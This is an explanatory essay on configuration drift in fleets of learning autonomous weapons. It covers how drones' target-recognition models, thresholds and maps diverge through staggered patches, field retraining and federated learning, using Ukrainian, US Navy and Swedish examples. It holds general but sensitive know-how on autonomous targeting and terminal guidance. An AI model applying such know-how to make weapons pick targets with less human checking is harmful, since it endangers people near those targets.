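# Configuration drift in fleets of learning autonomous weapons, and how a local commander can know what each unit runs

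## Learning weapons, their configuration, and the meaning of drift

Configuration drift is the growing difference between the software and settings on a machine and the ones its owner tested, approved and recorded. The term comes from server administration, where identical machines diverge as people patch, repair and adjust them one by one. Armed forces have the same problem with weapons whose software learns from data. A drone that recognises vehicles with a trained model can receive a new model from its maker and another from a workshop near the front. In some experimental designs, the drone can also alter its own model. After a few months, a dozen drones of one type may run several different models and behave differently.

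The problem affects the local commander, the officer who decides which units to send on a task. A unit here means one weapon or vehicle, not its type or, as in ordinary military speech, a body of troops. A fleet is all the units that one force operates together, whether of one type or several. The commander picks a unit expecting it to behave as others of its type did in tests or on the last mission. If its software has changed since then, that expectation may be wrong, and nobody can check once the unit is out of radio contact.

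### Autonomous weapons and their learned parts

The US Department of Defense's current policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator, even if an operator watches it and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. The department includes in this class a drone that homes by itself on a vehicle the pilot has marked. A type of target is too broad to count as the operator's choice, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of a given model would be autonomous.

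Software can therefore determine which of the two classes a weapon belongs to. If the pilot marks a truck and the drone flies the last stretch alone, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the same drone is loaded with a program that picks out the truck, it is autonomous. The definition may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the drones.

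The American definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on learning. A weapon can be autonomous with only hand-written rules, like the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, which homes on radar signals. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose a different test. The weapon must need machine learning to function, with the risks that brings, such as misidentified targets or worse performance after deployment. The learned part must also contribute to targeting or the use of force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it. This test is more useful for studying drift because it covers semi-autonomous drones. Even if a pilot chooses every target, an outdated model may switch from tracking the chosen truck to tracking a van beside it.

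A trained model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, engineers give the model examples, such as photographs with the vehicles marked, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. The weights then determine the model's output for any new picture. In weapons, the main use of such models is automatic target recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, divides target recognition into three steps. The software first detects anything of interest in the scene. It then classifies each object as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and in some products more finely. Finally, it tracks the object, updating its estimate of where the object is and where it is heading.

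Learned software also navigates. When jamming blocks satellite positioning, a drone can estimate its own movement from how the ground passes through the camera's view, or match the view against a stored map. In *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), by the news agency UNN, Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says her company uses map comparison for the final course correction. Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, combines the two functions. In a module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, which CSIS saw demonstrated, the pilot flips a switch to select a truck in the picture. One algorithm then follows the truck, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. Such systems also contain a good deal of ordinary code. ZIR, a competing kit, relies on the free autopilot program ArduPilot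 for its planned routes.

### Three times at which a weapon can learn

Nearly all learning happens before a weapon is fielded. Engineers collect data, train the model, test it and install it, and the weights then stay fixed until someone replaces them. ZIR's makers trained their recognition model on openly available images. Battlefield data is better, and Ukraine has begun to share it. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British firms can now use this data to develop drone software through a body called Avengers AI Labs.

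In local retraining, people at a field site closer to the front change a model's weights, perhaps using last week's footage of a new camouflage pattern, and somebody approves the new model before it goes into a unit. With in-field learning, the unit changes its own weights or parameters during use, and nobody approves each change.

Local retraining differs from learning in the field in that a person approves the new model before it is installed. The speed of learning does not distinguish them. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, adopts a definition of online learning as learning that updates on one data point at a time. A drone that did this in flight would be learning in the field, but so would a drone that stored a day's video and retrained itself overnight in its box. The place does not distinguish them either. An automatic process at a field workshop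 that retrained and installed models with no human decision in between would not be local retraining. *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that deployed systems should go on learning, draws a similar line, saying that scheduled retraining becomes genuine continual learning when the system itself triggers it as part of its autonomous operation.

Some adaptation is not learning. A drone that leans into a gust is applying an existing rule to a new input. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list "adaptivity" among the problems of military AI, but they define it as shifts in behaviour in response to new inputs, which can occur even in a model with frozen weights.

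### What forces had fielded by late 2026

Most of the machine learning now in combat is used for terminal guidance and target recognition, in large part because of jamming. According to CSIS, Russian forces surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot tends to lose control of the drone just before impact. A drone that locks onto its target from outside that range can complete the strike without a pilot. CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent for strikes without such guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. These estimates come from interviews, some with people who sell the equipment, and not from controlled trials, but it is plausible that guidance improves the success rate.

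Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it bought that year. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian formations were flying The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the firm's founder, told NPR that such software can also let a drone choose its target. The firm was still testing automatic targeting when he spoke to CSIS for the 2025 study. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports on a BBC interview with the analyst Rob Lee, who counts AI-equipped Molniya and Geran drones among the Russian weapons that strike Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv. He adds that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

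It is harder to establish whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements can both be true if "end-to-end" and "fully autonomous" mean different things. As they describe it, end-to-end autonomy includes working out a route and a method of attack when given only a goal, while under the American directive a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself. The V2U could meet the directive's definition without having end-to-end autonomy, though the paper does not make that distinction. Reports of robot-only operations don't resolve the question, because people may be controlling the robots remotely. Ukraine announced in April 2026 that drones and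 ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* noted that people had steered the robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

Judging by open sources, in-field learning is still a research subject. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a model for defence robots that learns a task from a few demonstrations and, after it leaves the lab, stores experience that differs slightly from its training. The paper's premise is that defence autonomy has so far consisted of surveillance and one-shot strike systems. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) still lists adapting quickly from limited experience, without losing stability or safety, as a key challenge for drones. *Position* criticizes many deployed systems for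 defaulting to fixed policies even in civilian software, where feedback is plentiful.

One passage in the 2025 CSIS study suggests otherwise. It describes drones that learn from each operation through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. But the study also reports that only basic object recognition and tracking were then in use, and that engineers frequently retrained models on new battlefield data. The passage is probably describing this retraining by engineers. Secret programmes for in-field learning could exist, but there are probably few, because a drone that destroys itself on its first attack cannot use what it learned. In-field learning would be useful in reusable drones, ground vehicles and boats.

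### Configuration, part by part

A unit's configuration is everything changeable in it that shapes its behaviour. The code is the hand-written program that reads the camera, runs the model and steers. The model's weights are usually a separate file, which engineers can replace without changing the code. Thresholds determine how the drone acts on the model's scores. If the model gives a shape a score of 0.72 for "tank", a drone with a threshold of 0.70 treats it as a target, while a drone with the same code and weights but a threshold of 0.80 flies on. Target data lists what the drone is to look for, and map data holds the terrain images it uses to find its position. Calibration records how a particular unit's sensors are positioned and how they respond. A one-degree error in a camera's recorded angle puts a point 500 metres away almost nine metres off, before any correction on the approach.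 The configuration also includes anything the unit has learned since installation, whether stored in the weights or in a separate memory.

"Changeable" needs a limit, since a drone's height, speed and battery charge also change and also affect what it does. These belong to its operating state, which the Department of Defense defines as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. The relation between the two is easiest to see in symbols. Write

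$$a = F_c(x, s)$$

where $x$ is what the sensors deliver, $s$ is the operating state, $a$ is the action and $c$ is the configuration. The configuration fixes the rule $F_c$; the state is part of what the rule works on. Weights that a drone alters in mid-flight belong to $c$ even if they vanish when it lands. A tracker that refreshes its stored picture of a turning truck sits on the border, and it seems sensible to count the picture as state so long as the drone discards it after the engagement. Designers have to decide such cases and write the decision down.

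The parts multiply. Suppose a force updates four of them separately (code, weights, target data and maps) and three versions of each are in circulation. Any version of one can sit beside any version of the others, which gives

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 81$$

possible configurations from only twelve files. Compatibility rules trim the number. If the newest code runs only with the newest weights, and the two older versions of the code only with the two older sets of weights, code and weights combine in five ways instead of nine, and the total falls to 45. If the force ships all four parts as one numbered package and forbids mixing, three remain. A small fleet can never hold all 81 at once. The trouble is that testers who tried each of the twelve files once, in some convenient combination, may not have tried the combination in the drone on the launcher.

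### Baseline, drift and heterogeneity

The baseline is the configuration that the responsible people tested, approved and recorded for a unit. Call it $B_i$ for unit $i$, and call the unit's actual configuration at time $t$ $C_i(t)$. The unit shows configuration drift when

$$C_i(t) \neq B_i .$$

A fleet is heterogeneous at time $t$ if $C_i(t) \neq C_j(t)$ for at least one pair of units. Drift is a difference between a unit and its record, so either can occur without the other. A force may approve one model for forest and another for open steppe, and record which drone has which; that fleet is heterogeneous but has not drifted. If a contractor loads the same unapproved patch into every drone in a uniform fleet, every drone has drifted but the fleet is still uniform. Heterogeneity can be known or unknown, and it causes little difficulty for a commander who has a list of which drone runs which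 model.

Drift can begin with a change to either the unit or its recorded baseline. Usually the unit changes. But if headquarters approves a new version and records it as the baseline for every drone, a drone that has sat untouched in a crate now differs from its baseline. The word "growing" in the definition describes the usual case, in which small differences accumulate, but one swapped file can cause drift and reinstalling the software can end it. The number of differing parts does not measure how much the drift matters, because one altered threshold may have more effect than a whole new map.

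Engineers use configuration management to keep $C$ and $B$ together. AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence procurement, takes its definition from the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-61A*. In substance, it means keeping what a product is and does in line with its requirements, its design and the information people use to operate it, for its whole life. The Department of Defense (2020) issued a later edition, MIL-HDBK-61B, which is guidance and cannot serve as a requirement.

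Configuration management has four activities. People identify each item, such as a weights file, by giving it a unique name. They control changes: someone proposes a change, others work out what else it affects, and an authority approves or refuses it. They keep status records, which for a fleet list the version each unit holds and the changes that are pending. They also audit, inspecting actual units and comparing them with the record. An audit of a drone could compare fingerprints, which are short strings calculated from a file that change if anything in the file changes. Attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware or code inside the unit, automates part of the audit.

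Learned software makes all four harder. In the handbook's scheme, baselines identify approved documents, and an inspector can compare a bracket with its drawing. An inspector cannot tell what a neural network will do from a drawing of it. The nearest equivalent is the weights file together with a record of the training data and the test results, so the baseline has to include them. Local retraining can still fit the scheme, since the new weights can be named, approved and recorded. In-field learning cannot fit it without some alteration, because the weights change before anyone has proposed a change, and the status record is out of date from the first update onward.

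### What drift is not

The concept closest to configuration drift is data drift, a change in the world that makes an unchanged model less accurate. Here $c$ stays fixed while the inputs $x$ move away from those of the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned in forest and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. New decoys and camouflage have the same effect without any change of place. They use "post-deployment drift" to mean a decline in performance over time, a symptom that either kind of drift could produce. Reinstalling the approved software fixes configuration drift but not data drift, which requires retraining. If retraining reaches some drones before others, it makes the fleet heterogeneous, so a force that retrains often to counter data drift will have more versions to keep track of.

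A malfunction is a fault in carrying out the rule, such as a cracked lens, a motor that sticks, or a processor that overheats. A unit can malfunction while matching its baseline exactly, and a drifted unit may work very well, perhaps better than the baseline. The Department of Defense uses a wider term, failure, for any real or apparent loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, and decoys. Malfunction and drift overlap in one case, when a memory fault scrambles some of the weights and so changes the unit's configuration.

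Tampering can cause configuration drift. If an enemy or a disloyal technician replaces a drone's weights, the resulting drift may look the same in an audit as drift from an honest mistake. Other interference leaves the configuration unchanged. A painted decoy or a false satellite signal acts through the input $x$, so every fingerprint in the drone will still match.

A change of operating mode alters $s$. The VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, according to CSIS. Its targeting function must be switched on with a PIN code before a mission. When jamming starts, a cruise mode holds the drone's height and direction, and after lock-on the system flies the drone to the target. Two drones with this system, one in cruise mode and one locked on, behave quite differently with identical software, so an observer should not infer drift from the difference. An update that adds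 a mode, however, changes the configuration even if the crew never selects that mode.

### Hard cases

Two drones can run identical weights and still have different configurations. CSIS describes how the makers of ZIR sell one kit for many airframes, with presets for common quadcopters. On fixed-wing drones they leave the placement of the camera to the manufacturer, and every new type of drone still needs manual adjustment, so fitting the kit can take up to a month. In two such drones, the same model can receive pictures that differ in angle, sharpness and vibration. Their configurations differ at least in calibration, and also in the camera where a crew can exchange it, so comparing only the weights would miss the difference. Neither drone has necessarily drifted, because each may match its own baseline.

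Next, suppose one version number covers two sets of weights. A workshop retrains the model in its drones, but the drones still report "build 7" because the number is stored in the code, which retraining doesn't change. The label is not part of the rule $F_c$, so drones with the same label can have different configurations. This is unknown heterogeneity, and it comes from a failure in the first activity of configuration management, because two different things were given the same name. The reverse mistake does less harm. If two sites give different numbers to the same files, the record shows a difference that does not exist, and someone loses time checking it.

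If a unit learned and was then reset, its drift is zero as long as the reset restored every part of the baseline, because drift is defined at a single moment. But a reset may restore the weights and leave behind an adjusted threshold or a stored target image, in which case the unit has still drifted. A complete reset also limits what a later inspection can show. If a unit attacked something on Tuesday and the crew reset it on Wednesday, an inspection on Thursday would find a perfect match with the baseline but would not show what the unit was running on Tuesday. An investigator needs $C_i(t)$ for the time of the attack, which only a log or a saved copy can supply.

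Finally, two units may learn separately and come to behave alike. They are heterogeneous, because their weights differ. It is tempting to object that a difference nobody can observe is no difference, and there is a mathematical case in which the objection is exactly right. Take a tiny network that computes

$$f(x) = 2\,g(3x) + 5\,g(x),$$

where $g$ is a fixed curve. A second network that stores the same two terms in the opposite order holds its weights in a different sequence, and its fingerprint differs, yet it gives the same output for every input. With ten such terms there are 3,628,800 orderings of one and the same function. Separately trained drones are rarely in this position, though. What people usually know about them is that they behaved alike on the inputs someone tried, which leaves open what they do with the rest. Keeping the definition tied to the configuration, and treating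 likeness of behaviour as a separate question for testing, avoids declaring two drones equal on the strength of a short afternoon at the range.

### A fleet of twelve drones

To illustrate these terms, a hypothetical local commander has twelve loitering drones of one type, which can circle over an area and wait for a target. The maker issues their software in numbered builds, each a complete package of code, weights, thresholds and data. This example involves build 7 and the newer build 8. Eight drones are in radio contact and four are not.

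| Drones | Radio contact | Latest report | Further information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | build 8 | none |
| 1 | yes | build 7 | none |
| 3 | yes | build 7 with locally retrained weights | none |
| 2 | no | build 7 | had downloaded build 8; no confirmation of installation |
| 2 | no | build 7 | no download on record |

The reports show at least three configurations among the eight drones in contact. There may be more, because the three drones described as "locally retrained" may not have received the same new weights. Those three have not drifted if the people who approved the retrained weights also recorded them as these drones' baseline. If the record still lists plain build 7, all three have drifted, though with approval. The single drone on build 7 has drifted only if its recorded baseline is now build 8. For the four drones out of contact, the commander has each one's last report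 and, in two cases, a download that may or may not have been installed.

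## How units of one fleet come to run different software

The commander's twelve drones could end up running different software without anyone being at fault. When headquarters releases an update, some drones may connect before others. A workshop may retrain a model on its own footage, or a battery may die halfway through an installation. Changing software only once a year would prevent most of this, but recognition models lose accuracy as the terrain and the enemy change, so the force's models would perform poorly by the end of the year.

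### The case for fast updates

The US Navy uses learned models on unmanned underwater vehicles to detect mines and other threats. Alex Campbell of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, quoted by Navy supplier Latent AI, points out that the seabed in the Red Sea does not look like the seabed off Hawaii, and that adversaries constantly change their tactics. Retraining the models on new data could take up to six months, and by then a vehicle might be working in another sea.

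Project AMMO (Automatic Target Recognition using Machine Learning Operations for Maritime Operations) was the Navy's attempt to shorten the wait. In autumn 2022, five companies agreed to build prototypes, according to ExecutiveBiz. According to *Arize Ai*, the Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry for one of the products, engineers monitor the fielded model, get data off the vehicles, retrain, and compile the new model for the particular computer on board.

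The Navy tried the tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Elsins, who works for Domino Data Lab, another of the five suppliers, also gives a few days, but a summary of a Domino case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives two weeks for deployment and two weeks for retraining. A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves five or six days, so the figures probably measure different things. All come from the project's sponsors and suppliers, but even the slowest would be a large improvement. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit announced the system in June 2024, as Verdict (2024) reports, and the suppliers' tools moved into production. AMMO's vehicles look for targets and do not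 attack them, but engineers could retrain a weapon's recognition model in the same way.

Scaleout Systems, a company founded by Uppsala University researchers, makes a similar argument for drones. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in the university's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* that without updates, models may lose their relevance just when forces need them most. In TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, he argues that the lasting advantage goes to a force that can release several new versions in a single day or operation. Peter Sarlin, whose drone software Nest is in a pilot programme with the Estonian and Finnish armed forces, told Sifted that model development never ends.

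Hellander and Sarlin both sell software for continual adaptation, and their argument would be stronger with figures for how quickly an unchanged model loses accuracy at the front. But the Navy had the same complaint before it hired anyone to fix the problem. Continual adaptation also requires every new version to reach every unit.

### Staggered patches

Suppose headquarters releases a patch, and each unit connects to the update server on a given day with probability $p$. A unit installs the patch the first time it connects. If days and units are independent of one another, the chance that a unit misses $t$ days in a row is

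$$(1-p)^t ,$$

which is also the expected share of the fleet still without the patch. With $p = 0.3$, the share after a week is $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, or about 8 per cent. That is roughly one drone in twelve. The chance that all twelve of a commander's drones have the patch by then is $(1-0.082)^{12}$, only about 36 per cent.

The formula assumes that a unit's chance of connecting today does not depend on whether it connected yesterday. Jamming breaks this assumption, because a drone in a jammed sector today will probably be in one tomorrow. Suppose 80 per cent of units are in quiet areas, where $p = 0.37$, and 20 per cent are in jammed areas, where $p = 0.02$. The average is still 0.3, but the results are very different.

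| Days after release | Unpatched if every unit has $p = 0.3$ | Unpatched with one fifth of units jammed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 21% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 11% |

The quiet units finish quickly, and the group that remains hardly shrinks. The curve $(1-p)^t$ is convex in $p$, so whatever the numbers, averaging it over unequal units never gives less than its value at the average $p$. A planner who uses one average for the whole fleet will therefore underestimate how many units are still unfinished.

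Jamming also makes neighbouring units miss the patch together. If twelve drones missed it independently, the chance that all of them would miss it for a whole week would be about one in ten trillion. If one jammer covers their launch site, that chance is the chance that the jammer stays on for a week. The fleet-wide average can then be correct even though one commander has twelve outdated drones and another has none. Outdated drones are also likely to be close to the enemy, where a patch against new decoys or camouflage would be most useful.

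More frequent releases widen the spread of versions across the fleet. Suppose headquarters issues a version every three days, and a unit that connects always takes the newest. With $p = 0.3$ and no jamming, just before each release about 34 per cent of units lack the current version, 12 per cent have missed at least two versions and 4 per cent have missed at least three. With one release every six months, practically every unit would be current before the next one. If the Navy used AMMO's savings to release models more often, it would have more versions in use at once.

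Small model files make updates slightly easier to deliver. Ultralytics (2026), which makes the YOLO object-detection models, lists the version Scaleout uses most at about 10.7 megabytes. Sending that file over a 100-kilobit-per-second radio link takes about 14 minutes, so a drone that gets only a few minutes of clear signal will need a download that can resume where it stopped. Forces may also give a patch to a few units first in case it has a fault. The fleet then runs different software, but someone has a list of which units received the patch.

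### Retraining at field sites

When patches reach units at different times, the units run older or newer versions from a single sequence. Local retraining creates several sequences. Hellander describes Scaleout's procedure in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, and Ultralytics adds some details about the equipment.

The drones' footage goes to a ground station with its own graphics processors. Software there selects the frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects. A shape that the current model scores at 0.52 for "truck" is usually more useful than one it scores at 0.99. A person labels the selected frames. According to Ultralytics, that person is usually an operator with no training in machine learning, and the software guides them through the work.

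Next comes fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further instead of starting again. The algorithm changes the weights $w$ in many small steps of the form

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g(w),$$

where $g(w)$ is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the new images rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The site then tests the new model on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with known answers. The candidate can also run in shadow mode, in which it receives the same pictures as the current model but has no control over anything. Staff can compare the two sets of outputs before an operator approves the candidate for installation.

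Two sites can follow this procedure faithfully and still end up with different models because they start with different footage. Their operators may also label the same kind of object differently, such as a burnt-out truck that one labels as a truck and another as wreckage. If one site missed the last central release, its fine-tuning also starts from older weights. The benchmark may not show these differences. Two models can each get 90 out of 100 images right but fail on a different ten, so they disagree on 20 images despite having the same score.

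Ultralytics claims that Scaleout's method cuts the time for a new model from weeks to hours. This is supplier marketing with no published measurement behind it, but the steps could plausibly fit into a day. TecnoAndroid describes retraining at platoon or company command posts. If three companies each approved four versions in a day, their drones could be running any of twelve new models by evening, and any drone that had not landed would still be running the old one.

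### Federated learning

Sites can pool what they learn without pooling their footage, which may be secret or too large to send. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting weights, or the change in them, to a central server. The server combines them and sends back a new shared model. The standard rule for this is federated averaging:

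$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k , \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of weights from site $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of training examples it used. Suppose sites A, B and C have 600, 300 and 100 labelled images, and after local training one particular weight stands at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90. The new shared value is

$$0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.45 .$$

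All three sites install 0.45 and begin the next round from there. At that moment the fleet is uniform again, which is why the method appeals to people worried about differences between units.

If C is jammed and misses the round, the server averages only A and B, with shares of two thirds and one third, and gets 0.40. C's absence therefore changes the model at the other two sites. Hellander says that a disconnected node in Scaleout's system keeps using its last approved model, so after five missed rounds C would be five versions behind.

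When C reconnects, any training it did while disconnected will have started from an old shared model, and averaging in the result at full weight pulls the new model partway back toward the old one. The server could give C's update less weight or reject it, but C would then lose some or all of what it had learned. Scaleout's promotional brochure, *Sovereign Edge AI Software*, promises that updates merge automatically on reconnection, but that promise doesn't cover how the merged model is tested.

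A break in the network can also leave a fleet with two versions of the shared model. Scaleout used Oracle's portable servers in FEDAIR, a NATO-backed project. Oracle describes local command centres that combine updates while cut off from central command, so learning continues during an outage. But if two centres lose contact with each other after round 12, each will produce its own round 13 from the sites it can reach. These two different models will have the same label unless it includes the centre as well as the round.

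Some heterogeneity is there by design. SOFF's *Scaleout Systems AB*, a profile published by the Swedish defence industry association, lists "per-node model personalisation" among the product's features. The reason for it is that a model fitted to everyone's average data may be poor at recognising what is peculiar to one place. A simple form of personalisation adds a local correction $\delta_k$ to the shared weights, so that site $k$ runs

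$$v_k = w + \delta_k .$$

The models at two sites then differ by $v_j - v_k = \delta_j - \delta_k$. The shared weights cancel, so further rounds of averaging cannot remove the difference while the sites keep their corrections. If a site adds a correction fitted to round 12 to the weights of round 13, it gets a combination that nobody has trained or tested, so it should refit the correction and repeat the benchmark after every round.

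### What the Swedish trials showed

Scaleout's work with BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer, is among the best-documented attempts to put retrainable models on attack drones. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Bofors is developing a cheap loitering munition called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) with several start-ups, and presented it as a concept in January 2026.

In the January demonstration described in Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located several targets, and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. After someone pressed a button to start the system, manual control was optional, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. People had set the limits of the mission beforehand, and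 Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. On these accounts the drone selected its own target within those limits, so it would probably count as autonomous under the American directive.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026) is an engineering account of a test in Karlskoga at −18 °C. A single drone, running a small detection model on its onboard computer, identified vehicles, estimated their positions, chose one and pursued it. If the target disappeared from view, the drone flew to the target's last known position and searched again. Scaleout reports that the position estimates settled within one or two metres of the true location. Tom's Hardware treats this test and the ALMA demonstration as separate events. They may be the same event, or part of the same series, because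 Hellander told TechRadar that the public demonstration with Bofors also took place at −18 °C. The accounts differ on the vehicles, though. The February article lists a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but no engineering vehicle.

None of these accounts describes a drone learning in flight, which is the important point for drift. The February article sets out five functions that Scaleout tested, from reconnaissance to steering, and all of them use an already trained model. It presents federated learning as a capability of the company's platform but reports no test of it in Karlskoga. *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, on Scaleout's website, advertises the Bofors demonstration as one in which drones could "learn and operate" in the Arctic, but the engineering account supports only the claim that they could operate.

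In a post of 30 June, Scaleout described a trial with the Swedish Air Force that came closer to testing how a learning network handles a lost link. According to Tom's Hardware, the network had two ground nodes, ALPHA at an air base with a stable connection and BRAVO in a laboratory in Uppsala. The team first degraded BRAVO's connection and then cut it. BRAVO kept detecting objects at the full frame rate and selecting frames for later training, and it stored its results locally. When the link came back, BRAVO sent the backlog in a fixed order, starting with a signal that it was working, followed by critical alerts, drift, model updates and telemetry.

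RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report by Ars Technica, goes further and says that field nodes could continue training after losing contact. The account in Tom's Hardware does not establish this, because selecting frames is only the first step of retraining. BRAVO's backlog does include model updates, which suggests that a disconnected node can produce them, but it isn't clear that BRAVO did so during the trial. The trial shows that a ground node can survive an outage and report afterwards, though the disconnected node was in a laboratory, with mains power and no one attacking it. Because of the order of the backlog, headquarters would learn that a node was still running some time before it learned about changes to the node's model.

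Tom's Hardware notes that all of this came before any procurement order or use in combat. In June 2026, Scaleout agreed to combine its software with computer-generated training images from the French firm AI Verse, which says that defence organisations in Ukraine use or test its images. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* says that nobody has independently verified the claimed improvements.

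### Learning during use

Scaleout's statements conflict on whether drones should learn during a mission. Its brochure describes a drone that loses its signal and "continues learning". But Hellander told TechRadar that small platforms typically only run a model in flight, with retraining and approval on the ground, and that uncontrolled retraining mid-mission causes serious assurance problems. Retraining also needs far more computing power than a drone's small computer usually has, according to Ultralytics. Hellander's description is the better guide to current practice because the demonstrations match it.

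If drones did learn in the field, they would diverge even if they began with identical software and had exactly the same experiences. The order would be enough. Take two drones that attack anything scoring above a threshold of 0.70, and suppose that after each encounter a drone moves its threshold halfway towards the score of the object it has just seen. Both meet a decoy that scores 0.90 and a real truck that scores 0.50. For the drone that meets the decoy first, the threshold goes

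$$0.70 \rightarrow 0.80 \rightarrow 0.65 ,$$

and for the one that meets the truck first,

$$0.70 \rightarrow 0.60 \rightarrow 0.75 .$$

A third object scoring 0.70 is now a target for the first drone and not for the second. The rule is crude, but the effect is general. In learning by small steps, each step starts from wherever the previous one ended. If a drone learns from experience A and then B, its final weights differ from those it would have reached in the opposite order by approximately

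$$\eta^2 \,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B),$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for the two experiences at the starting weights, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how those gradients change as the weights change. In the threshold example $\eta$ is 0.5, both $H$ are 1, and the gradients are −0.2 and 0.2, which gives a difference of −0.10, exactly the gap between 0.65 and 0.75.

Because $\eta$ is squared, the order of any one pair of experiences makes very little difference when the steps are small. Over many similar encounters, some of these differences will average out, but a drone's learning also affects what it encounters next, which works against the averaging. The drone with the lower threshold turns aside for more objects, sees them at close range and learns from those views, while the other flies past. After a week, the two drones differ in which experiences they have had as well as in their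 order.

If a drone stored its starting weights and every experience in order, engineers could repeat the learning on the ground and recover the weights it had at any moment, provided the calculation was exactly repeatable. However, a small drone would have to store a lot of video, and the record would not help a commander while the drone was away.

### Suppliers, settings and failed installations

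Even a drone that doesn't learn may run software from several companies, each with its own update schedule. The drone in Scaleout's February test combined an Airolit airframe, an Nvidia computer, an Ultralytics detection model and Scaleout's management software. Ultralytics now recommends YOLO26 for most new projects, but Scaleout most often uses the older YOLOv8 nano. A second manufacturer that followed the current advice would deliver drones that use a different model family for the same job. Hellander lists safe updates across a mixed fleet among the hardest problems of deployment. Red Hat, which sells software for managing remote devices, warns that inconsistent platforms become a liability as fleets grow to thousands. Both have a product to sell, but AMMO's requirements also include compiling models for particular hardware.

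Compilation is an easily overlooked source of difference. It converts a trained model into a form that suits one type of processor, and often rounds the weights to save memory and time. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values. If those values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.4537 becomes 0.45 on one drone, while a drone that uses more precise numbers keeps it almost unchanged. Both drones received the same approved model but run different files with different fingerprints, so the baseline has to record the compiled file for each type of computer as well as the original model.

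Mission settings vary more often than models do. Scaleout's drone ranks targets with a weighted formula whose criteria people can configure for each mission, so two drones with the same model can prefer different vehicles. The drone also estimates distance from the known size of a target:

$$d = \frac{fH}{h},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $H$ the real height of the object and $h$ its height in the picture in pixels. If one drone's target data gives a truck's height as 2.5 metres and another's gives 3.0, the second will place the same truck 20 per cent farther away. A crew that enters such settings before take-off may not think of itself as changing the software.

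Installations also fail. Suppose an update has four parts and each installs correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 4 per cent of units will end up with an incomplete update, and in a fleet of twelve the chance of at least one such unit is 38 per cent. The usual protection is for the unit to write the new version beside the old one, check it, and switch over only if the whole package is sound. If the new version then fails to start, the unit returns to the old one. This prevents most mixtures of old and new parts, but the server's record can be wrong if it marked the update as complete when the download finished. The record could be wrong in this way for the two drones in the example that had downloaded build 8 without confirming its installation.

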